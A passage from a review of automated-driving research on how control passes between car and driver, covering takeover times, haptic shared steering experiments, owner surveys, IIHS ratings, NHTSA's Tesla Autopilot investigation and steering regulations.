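| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
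| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of request each rest on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time, so takeover time partly reflects how soon they choose to act as well as how soon they could. Practice also affects takeover time, and participants in the guidance experiments below all did repeated takeovers.

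Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual takeover times could be much longer than the averages and that the analysis did not measure how well people took over. In one experiment, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need 6.1 seconds, leaving less than a second of the 7-second time budget.

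That example comes from Liang, Calvert and van Lint's later review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). They argue that no fixed time budget suits every driver and situation, and propose adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time. In the experiments they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of the budget therefore falls after the driver first steers or brakes, when steering guidance could help. If the budget is very long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

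Liang and colleagues also report a large gap between simulators and real cars. In 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. The manufacturers' drivers may have been watching the road more closely, so ordinary owners might not be as quick.

### Guidance that stays on after the driver intervenes

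Van Dintel compared an instant switch with haptic shared control in a moving-base driving simulator. The analysis covered 30 drivers aged 22 to 62. They played Angry Birds on a touch screen while the car drove itself at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. A stationary car then appeared ahead, and a beep and a flashing icon signalled them to take over. They had either 5 or 7 seconds to move into the next lane. Each driver did this ten times with each scheme.

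Under traded control, the automation switched off completely when the driver pushed the wheel with more than 2 newton metres or pressed the brake. This torque threshold is ten times the one George and colleagues used. Under shared control, the same actions reduced the automation's authority enough for the driver to steer with its guidance. The guidance stayed at this reduced level until the driver switched it off or restarted the automation. When the car was about to cross a lane marking, the guidance switched to a smooth path into the next lane, which always took 4 seconds.

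| Measure | Shared control compared with the instant switch | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | No reliable difference | not reported |
| Lowest time to collision | Longer | under 0.01 |
| Highest sideways acceleration | Lower | under 0.05 |
| Variation around the driver's own average path | Smaller | under 0.01 |
| Gap when passing the stationary car | Smaller | under 0.01 |
| Rated usefulness | No reliable difference | 0.095 |
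| Rated satisfaction | No reliable difference | 0.847 |

Drivers with guidance steered clear of the stationary car sooner and more gently, but passed closer to it. Van Dintel attributes the smaller gap to the fixed lane-change path. With a 5-second time budget, drivers reacted after about 2 seconds, which left 3 seconds for a 4-second manoeuvre, so the guidance had not finished the lane change when they reached the stationary car. Drivers wanted to turn more sharply than the guidance did, and torque conflict was much higher with the 5-second budget than with 7 seconds.

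The steadier paths are weak evidence that drivers had recovered, because guidance that follows the same 4-second path every time will make a driver's lane changes resemble one another either way. The collisions are also weak evidence about the effect of guidance. Four happened with the instant switch and one with shared control, but in all five the driver failed to react in time, and the two schemes were identical until the driver intervened. Van Dintel replaced these cases with the average of the driver's other attempts, so the time-to-collision results leave out the worst outcomes.

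A logging error affected 45 of the 150 instant-switch takeovers that should have allowed 7 seconds, and drivers got only 5. Van Dintel moved these to the 5-second group, which kept the time budgets correct but meant that the averages were based on unequal numbers of takeovers.

An article in *SAE Level-3 Automation* on the study (van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) concludes that shared control improves safety and driver performance but needs to adapt to the urgency of the situation and the driver's intentions. Cruden, the simulator's maker, describes a proposal to base the lane-change path on the driver's steering instead of a fixed duration, so a driver who turned sharply would get a faster path.

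Earlier evidence is mixed on whether gradual transfer is better. Van Dintel cites an experiment in which the automation's strength fell steadily after the driver began to steer. Drivers kept a steadier position than when the automation shut down at the takeover request, but not reliably steadier than when it shut down once they intervened. Keeping the automation on until the driver intervened may have mattered more than reducing its strength gradually.

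### Estimating and raising the driver's share

A car that returns control gradually needs some way to judge how much the driver can handle. Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, built one into a real sport utility vehicle. It works in five steps:

1. A driver-monitoring system rates attention as high or low from posture, gaze and blinking. The car also estimates the stiffness of the driver's arms from the wheel and treats anything above 2.5 newton metres per radian as ready to steer.
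2. From these two ratings, the car classes the driver's ability as low, medium or high and sets the largest share of the steering the driver may have: 30%, 60%, or 90 to 100%.
3. It compares the driver's torque with the torque needed to follow the automation's path.
4. While the driver's share is below 60%, the wheel guides the driver towards the required steering, using a prediction of how the driver will respond. Above 60%, it only corrects the driver's torque.
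5. When the driver's share has stayed between 90% and 100% for 1.5 seconds, the automation switches off.

With w as the driver's actual share, w_max as the permitted share, D as the driver's torque and T as the torque needed for the automation's path, the third step is:

w = min(w_max, D/T)

In the correcting phase, the torque H that the driver feels from the automation, and the torque A that the automation sends directly to the car's steering without passing it through the wheel, are:

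H = w_max·T − D

A = T − D − H

Suppose a bend needs 1 newton metre of steering torque, the permitted share is 90% and the driver supplies 0.7. The wheel adds 0.2 and the automation sends the remaining 0.1 to the steering. Once the driver has supplied at least 0.9 for 1.5 seconds, the takeover is complete.

Twenty-six people aged 22 to 50 tested the system on a closed site at 10 metres per second. They read news on a phone until a beep and a text message signalled them to take over, either in a gentle bend or just before a lane change. They faced no obstacle or fixed deadline, but had been told in advance to respond as soon as possible. For comparison, they also drove with a simpler system whose torque faded at 2.5 newton metres per second. At that rate, a torque of 1 newton metre disappears in 0.4 seconds, so control switched almost instantly.

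With steering guidance, average takeover time fell from 8.0 to 4.4 seconds in the bend and from 7.9 to 4.4 seconds in the lane change. Lv and colleagues report a 51% reduction for the bend, although these averages give 45%. Drivers also differed less in their average torque in the bend, where the standard deviation fell from 0.21 to 0.07 newton metres.

These times are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 2.72 seconds, because Lv and colleagues measured until the driver's steering had stabilised. This is a better measure of recovery than the first movement of the wheel, but it defines good steering as supplying the torque that the automation would have used. The guidance pushes drivers towards that torque, so it was likely to score well. The formula also caps the share, so a driver who pushes twice as hard as necessary can still count as fully in control.

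A more serious problem with the equations is that the three torques always add up to T, whatever the driver does, because the automation makes up any difference. Until the takeover is complete, the driver's share measures how closely the driver imitates the automation, not how much the driver can change the car's path. The automation would counteract a driver who steered against it to avoid a pedestrian, and the driver would also fail the test for regaining control. Lv and colleagues did not test emergencies, and they acknowledge that the measure does not work on a straight road, where the required torque is close to zero.

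### Sharing the pedals as well as the wheel

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, used input mixing instead of haptic torque. Their simulator mixed the driver's steering and pedal inputs equally with those of an experienced driver, recorded earlier on the same route. The 32 participants, aged 22 to 34, followed another car along a foggy urban road. The automation handed over completely after some takeover requests and kept its half of the control input after others.

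The car in front braked at 9.8 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can. It braked one second after the takeover request in the ordinary scenario and at the same moment as the request in the urgent one, so drivers in the urgent scenario had no advance warning.

Shared control increased the minimum time to collision in both the ordinary scenario (p = 0.024) and the urgent one (p = 0.044). It did not reliably reduce how long drivers spent dangerously close to the car in front. In the urgent scenario, this time varied more between drivers under shared control, and several of them crashed.

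Shared control looks better when each driver is compared with their own manual takeovers. In the urgent scenario, 26 of the 32 drivers gained more than 0.2 seconds of time to collision with shared control, five changed little and one lost more than 0.2 seconds. The others who crashed must have come nearly as close to crashing without shared control, or their averages hid the difference.

Zhou and colleagues link worse performance under shared control to higher mental workload and recommend training. The link depends heavily on one 22-year-old man, whose workload rating rose by 18.67 points. They also suggest that shared control suits women better, because all ten women were among the 26 drivers who improved. If sex made no difference, all ten women would still be in that group about 8% of the time.

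Fixed half-and-half blending is more directly dangerous. If the driver brakes fully and the recorded driver does not brake, the car receives half the braking input. At 50 km/h, this could double the stopping distance from about 12 to 24 metres, assuming that full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second squared and half the input gives half the deceleration. If haptic guidance acted only on the steering wheel, the brake pedal would still work normally.

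### Guidance around a sudden obstacle

The largest reduction in collisions comes from Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*. Twenty-three people who had never used automated driving sat in a simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway at 80 km/h. As boxes fell onto the road 100 metres ahead, the car requested a takeover, 4.5 seconds before it would reach them. In half the runs, a spring-like torque turned the steering wheel towards a path around the boxes.

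| What the driver was doing | Collisions without guidance | Collisions with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 15 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Naming the colours of words on a phone | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| Finding screws in a bag of small balls | 18 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Typing text backwards on a phone | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

Across all four conditions, collisions fell from 74% to 30% with steering guidance, and the reductions were reliable for each of the three distracting tasks. Drivers without a distracting task reacted sooner and overrode the guidance, so it had less time to help them. They still hit the boxes in 9 of 23 guided runs, although collision rates with guidance did not differ reliably between tasks.

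Reaction time is harder to interpret. It ended when the wheel had turned 2 degrees, and Morales-Alvarez and colleagues say that the guidance began the manoeuvre before the driver did. Some of the recorded times may therefore show when the motor turned the wheel, not when the driver reacted. For the same reason, the collision results partly reflect automatic evasive steering, which the driver was free to resist.

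The crash rates are also very high for the time available. Van Dintel's drivers crashed about 1% of the time in the 5-second condition, with only half a second more. Differences in simulators, obstacles and practice probably explain most of this gap, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other cars.

### When the guidance is wrong

None of these four experiments tested guidance that steered towards a hazard. This is a serious gap, because a car normally issues a takeover request when its automation has reached a limit, and a driver who follows the guidance just afterwards is trusting the car's plan.

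Whether it makes sense to continue steering guidance during a takeover depends on the reason for the takeover request. If the car is leaving the stretch of motorway where its automation may operate, it can still detect the lane, and its guidance should be as good as before. If a camera has failed, the guidance may contain the same error that prompted the request. Lv and colleagues explicitly assume that the automation can still calculate the right torque throughout the takeover. Zhou and colleagues' ordinary scenario represented a fault such as a sensor failure, yet the simulator continued to supply an expert's recorded inputs, which a real car with a failed sensor would not have.

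Correct guidance can still obstruct a driver who chooses another safe path. Suppose the guidance turns the wheel 10 degrees left towards an empty lane, while the driver prefers the hard shoulder and turns 10 degrees right. With the stiffness in the earlier worked example, the driver has to overcome 3 newton metres of opposing torque just after looking up from a phone. Van Dintel's guidance largely avoids this problem by selecting a lane only after the driver heads for a lane marking. It still caused conflict because it did not follow the driver's choice of speed.

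Van Dintel suggests that the car might sometimes need to overrule a driver who has not yet understood the traffic. As a general rule, this would let the automation override the driver when it has warned that it cannot handle the situation alone.

Newer work tries to match the transfer to the individual driver. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) proposes shifting authority according to the driver's performance and preferred way of steering. This method improved tracking and stability in simulations of standard lane changes, but no human drivers took part. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recorded people's steering, braking and acceleration in the first seconds after a handover to model how they recover. A good model of this recovery could help a car recognise when a driver is steering competently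 along a path the car had not planned.

### What the experiments say about felt control

None of the four guidance studies reports a rating of how much control drivers felt they had. Van Dintel asked about usefulness and satisfaction, and Zhou and colleagues about workload. Lv and colleagues asked whether drivers noticed a difference between the two systems and how pleasant the new one felt, and drivers found it slightly different and pleasant. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues report no ratings.

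A pleasant takeover could even mislead drivers. Those using Lv and colleagues' system might feel in control, like the people in Ueda and colleagues' joystick task, although the automation was making up for their mistakes.

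## Cars on the road: surveys, field studies, investigations and rules

Drivers can test whether the lane centring in a production car works more like shared or traded control by steering gently towards one side of the lane without leaving it. The lane centring then stays on, pauses and resumes by itself, or switches off until the driver reactivates it.

### How cars on sale respond when the driver steers

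The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, uses this manoeuvre in its ratings of Level 2 systems. It favours lane centring that stays on while the driver steers within the lane, which the industry calls cooperative steering. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), only three of 14 systems switched off lane centring when the driver steered: General Motors' (GM) Super Cruise and both of Tesla's systems.

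IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) gives more detail on four systems.

| System | Lane centring while the driver steers within the lane | How it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | Already on |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | Already on |
| GM Super Cruise | Stops | By itself, but only after the driver has re-centred the car and stopped steering, sometimes with a delay |
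| Tesla Autopilot | Stops | The driver must reactivate it |

Drivers often move to one side of the lane to leave more room while passing a lorry. Ford's and Nissan's systems keep helping them steer during the pass. With Super Cruise, they steer alone until they have returned to the middle of the lane, and with Autopilot they also have to switch the automated steering back on.

These results come from tests up to 2024. Carmakers can change the steering response with a software update, so the same model may respond differently in late 2026.

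Cooperative steering is defined more loosely than haptic shared control. IIHS counts a system as staying on even if its steering support weakens while the driver steers. Some carmakers make the wheel resist strongly at first and then quickly ease off as the driver keeps turning, which helps a driver who has just taken hold of the wheel. Other systems stay on but resist so much that owners complain of having to fight them. A driver could therefore find some cooperative systems much more tiring to correct than others.

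### What 1,260 owners said they would do

In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) asked owners of the four systems how they would behave in traffic. About 315 owners of each brand completed the online survey between August 2023 and March 2024. All used their system at least sometimes and had passed a short test on reading its display.

The owners watched three videos filmed from a car of their own brand, with the automation switched on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was running along the lane line beside it. In the third, the pickup and trailer first swerved in and out of their lane several times, as if the driver were losing control.

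Owners of cooperative systems (Ford and Nissan) were 40% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer. The difference was 48% for the swerving trailer, and on the clear road there was practically none. These figures allow for how often each person normally drove hands-free. Mueller and colleagues calculated them from odds ratios, using

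relative likelihood = OR / [(1 − P₀) + P₀·OR]

OR is the odds ratio from the regression, and P₀ is the share of Tesla and GM owners who gave the answer. With a P₀ of 10%, an odds ratio of 0.49 gives a relative likelihood of 0.52, which means the answer is 48% less likely.

The percentages sound larger than the differences between the groups, because few people in any group would have left their hands off.

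| Share who would have no hands on the wheel | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Steady trailer on the lane line | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Swerving trailer | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

For the swerving trailer, the average falls from 10% among Tesla and GM owners to 5% among Ford and Nissan owners. If cooperative steering caused the whole difference, it would put at least one more hand on the wheel in about five cars out of 100. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the steady trailer that runs from 9% to 61% less likely.

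Owners of cooperative systems were also more willing to steer. They were 36% more likely to say they would move to one side of the lane on the clear road, 26% more likely beside the steady trailer and 29% more likely beside the swerving one. When the trailer swerved, 41% of Nissan owners and 44% of Ford owners said they would move over, compared with 33% of both Tesla and GM owners.

### Cooperative steering or different customers

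The survey compared people who had chosen different cars, so the differences may come from the owners or from other features of the cars. Even with the automation switched off, 27% of Ford owners and 29% of Nissan owners said they would steer to one side on a clear road, compared with 16% of Tesla owners and 19% of GM owners. Mueller and colleagues adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for every difference between the groups.

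Another problem is that the study included only two brands with each steering design. For both trailer videos, Ford and Nissan had the two lowest shares of hands-off drivers. If the brands differed for reasons unrelated to cooperative steering, those two would still come lowest one time in six. The p-values of 0.02 and 0.002 make the evidence look much stronger because they treat each owner as separate evidence about the steering design.

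Hands-free capability is a less likely explanation, because each of the two groups happened to include one hands-free system and one hands-on system. Ford's and GM's systems allow hands-free driving on some roads, while Nissan's and Tesla's require hands on the wheel. When systems of the same type are compared, fewer Ford than GM owners would have kept their hands off the wheel beside either trailer, and fewer Nissan than Tesla owners would have done so.

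Owners' beliefs about their cars make the result harder to explain. After watching the lane manoeuvre on video, most people in each of the four groups thought that their lane centring stayed on while they steered. Only a small minority in any group thought it switched off completely, although Tesla's did. IIHS quotes Mueller's suggestion that drivers may intervene less because repeatedly reactivating the system is a nuisance. But Tesla owners who had often had to reactivate it should know that lane centring switches off when they steer.

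Mueller and colleagues conclude that the design affects drivers implicitly. This is possible, since people can form a habit without being able to say what led to it. But owners who rarely steer against the automation, and so have never learned how it responds, could give the same answers. A stronger test would randomly assign owners of the same car model to one of two versions of the steering software.

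The owners' general preferences give little support to the idea that cooperative steering makes people want to steer. Only 18% of Ford and Nissan owners at least somewhat preferred to be involved in the steering, compared with 16% for GM and 13% for Tesla. In each group, between 66% and 76% preferred to let the system steer. Most systems allow the driver to steer but require at most a hand on the wheel or an occasional nudge. Mueller and colleagues suggest requiring continuous participation, but acknowledge that a driver on a straight motorway has little steering to do.

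At least 85% of each group in the survey liked their system's steering assistance, but this result also needs careful interpretation because Mueller and colleagues excluded 179 people who rarely or never switched their system on. The results would therefore leave out drivers who had given up on a system that resisted their steering. This makes the survey compatible with Kidd and colleagues' 2017 finding that drivers had little trust in lane-keeping assistance.

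The survey did not measure steering resistance or ask owners how much control they felt they had. It also recorded only what people said they would do after watching a video of under 30 seconds. They may behave differently on a long drive.

### Drivers after a month with lane centring

Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed volunteers who borrowed a car for a month. In the first study, ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. According to the correction in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), by the end of the month the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The original announcement gave the increase in disengagement as more than twofold,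 but the researchers raised the estimate after finding errors in how they had coded the videos.

Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, and a large multiple can be a small change if the behaviour was rare to begin with. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) gives a clearer idea of the scale, from a later study of 29 S90 drivers. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it.

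The cars received two software updates during that study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group drove after updates to both the lane centring and the attention reminders. Its drivers did not become more distracted, but they were distracted for more than 30% of their time with Pilot Assist throughout the month. The researchers could not attribute this difference between the groups to the updates, because they had also begun to recruit people who drove more on motorways.

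These findings are some evidence against Abbink's argument that drivers who share the steering stay involved. Pilot Assist guides the wheel haptically, and the S90 was not among the cars that switched off lane centring in the 2024 ratings, but its drivers still became distracted. However, neither study included a comparable car with lane centring that switched off, so drivers might have disengaged more under traded control.

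The first study also suggests a limit to any benefit from haptic guidance, which works only while drivers hold the wheel. If they let go more often as they gain experience, steering designed for shared control becomes closer to traded control in practice.

Attention reminders can get drivers to keep a hand near the wheel without getting them to pay attention to the road. In a separate month-long study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. At the time, Autopilot checked for the driver's hands only by sensing torque on the wheel. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

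The drivers quickly learned what the system required. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers usually stopped the alert by nudging the wheel. Over the month, they looked away more and did more unrelated activities around the time of the alerts, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards. A nudge therefore showed that the driver had responded to the reminder, but not that they had checked what the car was doing.

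### Resistance and release in Tesla's Autopilot

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined the same kind of disengagement through crashes. It closed its Autopilot investigation, EA22002, on 25 April 2024. The closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes weak checks on driver engagement combined with automation that encouraged drivers' confidence. The findings about steering are in a companion document, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

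According to that document, Autopilot differed from the other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested because it "presented resistance when drivers attempted to provide manual steering inputs". Autosteer, the lane-centring part of Autopilot, deactivated when drivers tried to adjust the steering. NHTSA judged that this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems paused lane centring and then resumed it without further action by the driver.

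The driver therefore has to push against the automation and then loses its help completely, which combines a disadvantage of each scheme. NHTSA did not publish the torque at which Autosteer disengaged, so its finding cannot be used to compare Autopilot with the 0.2 newton metre threshold in George and colleagues' simulator.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on during or shortly before the crash. It set aside 489 of them because, for example, the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

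- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident, and the car left its lane.

Most of the drivers in the frontal crashes had time to act. For 109 of them, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten in 19 of those. In the 135 incidents for which NHTSA had records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered less than a second before impact.

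Resistance at the wheel could have stopped only a few of these drivers, because most had barely begun to steer. If resistance contributed, it probably did so earlier, as drivers learned to leave the wheel alone. NHTSA bases this on its evaluation of the car's design, and did not measure whether owners steered less often because Autopilot resisted them.

### Switching off the steering by accident

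In the 111 accidental overrides, Autosteer switched off but adaptive cruise control stayed on. The car therefore kept its speed while nobody was steering, and a driver who had not noticed the change might have felt little difference until the car drifted. The simulator experiments did not test this danger of traded control.

NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail. In 43 of them, the driver's torque overrode the automation less than five seconds before the crash. At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in five seconds. Some drivers pushed past the override threshold in one movement, while others changed the car's heading through intermittent steering.

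Autopilot's hands-on-wheel check may have made it easier to override Autosteer by accident. To satisfy the check by steering, drivers had to turn the wheel hard enough for the sensor to detect, but not hard enough to cancel Autosteer. NHTSA did not establish how many of the accidental overrides began with an attempt to stop a hands-on-wheel reminder. It attributed the crashes mainly to the combination of driver disengagement and the system's design.

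A higher override threshold would prevent some accidental switching but would make deliberate corrections harder. Lane centring that pauses and resumes by itself partly avoids this trade-off, since an accidental nudge would not leave the driver without steering support for long. But like George and colleagues' traded control, it may resume before the driver wants it to.

The crash counts cannot show which steering design is safer overall. NHTSA says Tesla mostly receives automatic data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved airbags. Most other carmakers that NHTSA questioned learned of crashes mainly from customers' claims. Cars with cooperative steering might have had similar crashes that never reached NHTSA. Without reliable mileage and crash totals for each system, nobody can calculate comparable rates. NHTSA acknowledged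 the gaps and said it had relied on the circumstances of the crashes as well as their number.

### What followed the Autopilot recall

Tesla recalled just over two million US cars in December 2023, before NHTSA closed the investigation. The recall's software update enlarged some warnings and increased driver monitoring just after Autopilot was activated and near traffic controls off the motorway. It also added a one-week suspension of Autopilot for repeated inattention and a new way to switch Autopilot on.

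With the new setting, which required a single pull of the stalk instead of two, an accidental override switched off the cruise control as well as Autosteer. The car then slowed noticeably, which gave the driver a clue that nobody was steering. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) explains that the setting was optional and off by default in cars that received the recall as an update. Drivers who turned it on could switch it off again, even while moving.

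None of the five changes kept Autosteer on when the driver steered. With the single-pull setting, an override turns off cruise control as well as Autosteer. This makes the change of control clearer, but it may also make drivers more reluctant to correct the car's position in the lane, because a small correction could turn off both.

When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. By May 2024 it had identified 20 crashes in cars with the updated software, including nine frontal crashes and five after an accidental steering override. NHTSA did not report whether those five drivers had turned on the single-pull setting. At its test centre, it also found no difference between the old and updated software in when driver warnings began if the cabin camera was covered.

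By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received the update, according to Tesla's figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures don't measure how many drivers use the optional setting or whether drivers intervene sooner.

NHTSA has since widened its investigation of Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which drivers must also supervise. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in March 2026 the investigation was expanded to about 3.2 million vehicles and moved to a stage that typically precedes a recall. The concerns include crashes in poor visibility and whether the car warns drivers adequately, which relate more to silent failure than to steering resistance.

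### What rules and ratings measure

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) includes a direct test of cooperative steering. The test takes place on a straight road with clear markings, at the speed limit or at 72 km/h on a test track. With the automation on, the driver steers until a front wheel is within 30 cm of the lane line, holds the car there for at least five seconds and lets go. The driver repeats the manoeuvre three times, and the worst result determines the rating.

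| Rating | Response of the lane centring | Demerits |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Stays active throughout | 0 |
| Acceptable | Pauses, returns by itself within three seconds after the driver stops steering, and the car clearly signals the change | 3 |
| Marginal | Pauses and returns in the same way, but without a clear signal | 6 |
| Poor | Switches off, and the driver must reactivate it | 10 |

A system needs fewer than ten demerits for a good overall rating, so a poor result on this test is enough to prevent one. Other categories count for much more, with 30 demerits for poor driver monitoring and 50 for poor use of safety features such as seat belts. In the first ratings, Super Cruise switched off its lane centring when the driver steered but still earned a marginal overall rating, because it did well on reminders, emergency procedures and safety features. Eleven systems were rated poor overall,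 although most of them did not switch off their lane centring when the driver steered.

The test would give George and colleagues' shared control a good rating. Their traded control would probably be marginal, since it resumed about a second after the driver relaxed, with no tone or light to mark the change. But the test could give a good rating to both a wheel that yielded easily and one that strongly resisted the driver, as long as the lane centring stayed on. It also uses a gentle, planned manoeuvre, so it does not measure how quickly a surprised driver would correct a silent failure.

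In Europe, UN Regulation 79, which governs steering equipment, limits the force needed to override lane centring to 50 newtons at the steering wheel. On a wheel 40 cm across, that is a torque of 10 newton metres, which is 50 times the threshold in George and colleagues' traded control and five times the one in van Dintel's takeover experiment.

This limit keeps the wheel's torque low enough for drivers to overpower, but does not guarantee that they can do so in time. In the Michigan emergency experiment, holding the stiff wheel 10 degrees from the automation's target took less than a third of the permitted torque, yet nearly all the drivers who used that wheel crashed when the automation swerved into oncoming traffic.

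UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It requires that drivers be able to override the system and that the car monitor whether they are engaged. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, grades assisted driving. IIHS noted in 2020 that those ratings covered attention monitoring as well as how well the automation controlled speed and steering.

These rules and ratings are based on the car's response and the safeguards around it. None sets a pass mark for drivers' sense of agency or their ratings of perceived control. A carmaker could therefore meet the force limit and earn a good cooperative-steering rating without knowing whether drivers felt in control, or whether that feeling made them more ready to intervene.

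### Level 3 and driverless cars in late 2026

Level 3 remains rare in private cars as carmakers retreat from it, while companies are putting more cars on the road that need no driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of their safety certification the same day. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the number of Tesla robotaxis, including Model Ys, at 1,000. IIHS reported in July that Waymo's driverless vehicles had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers.
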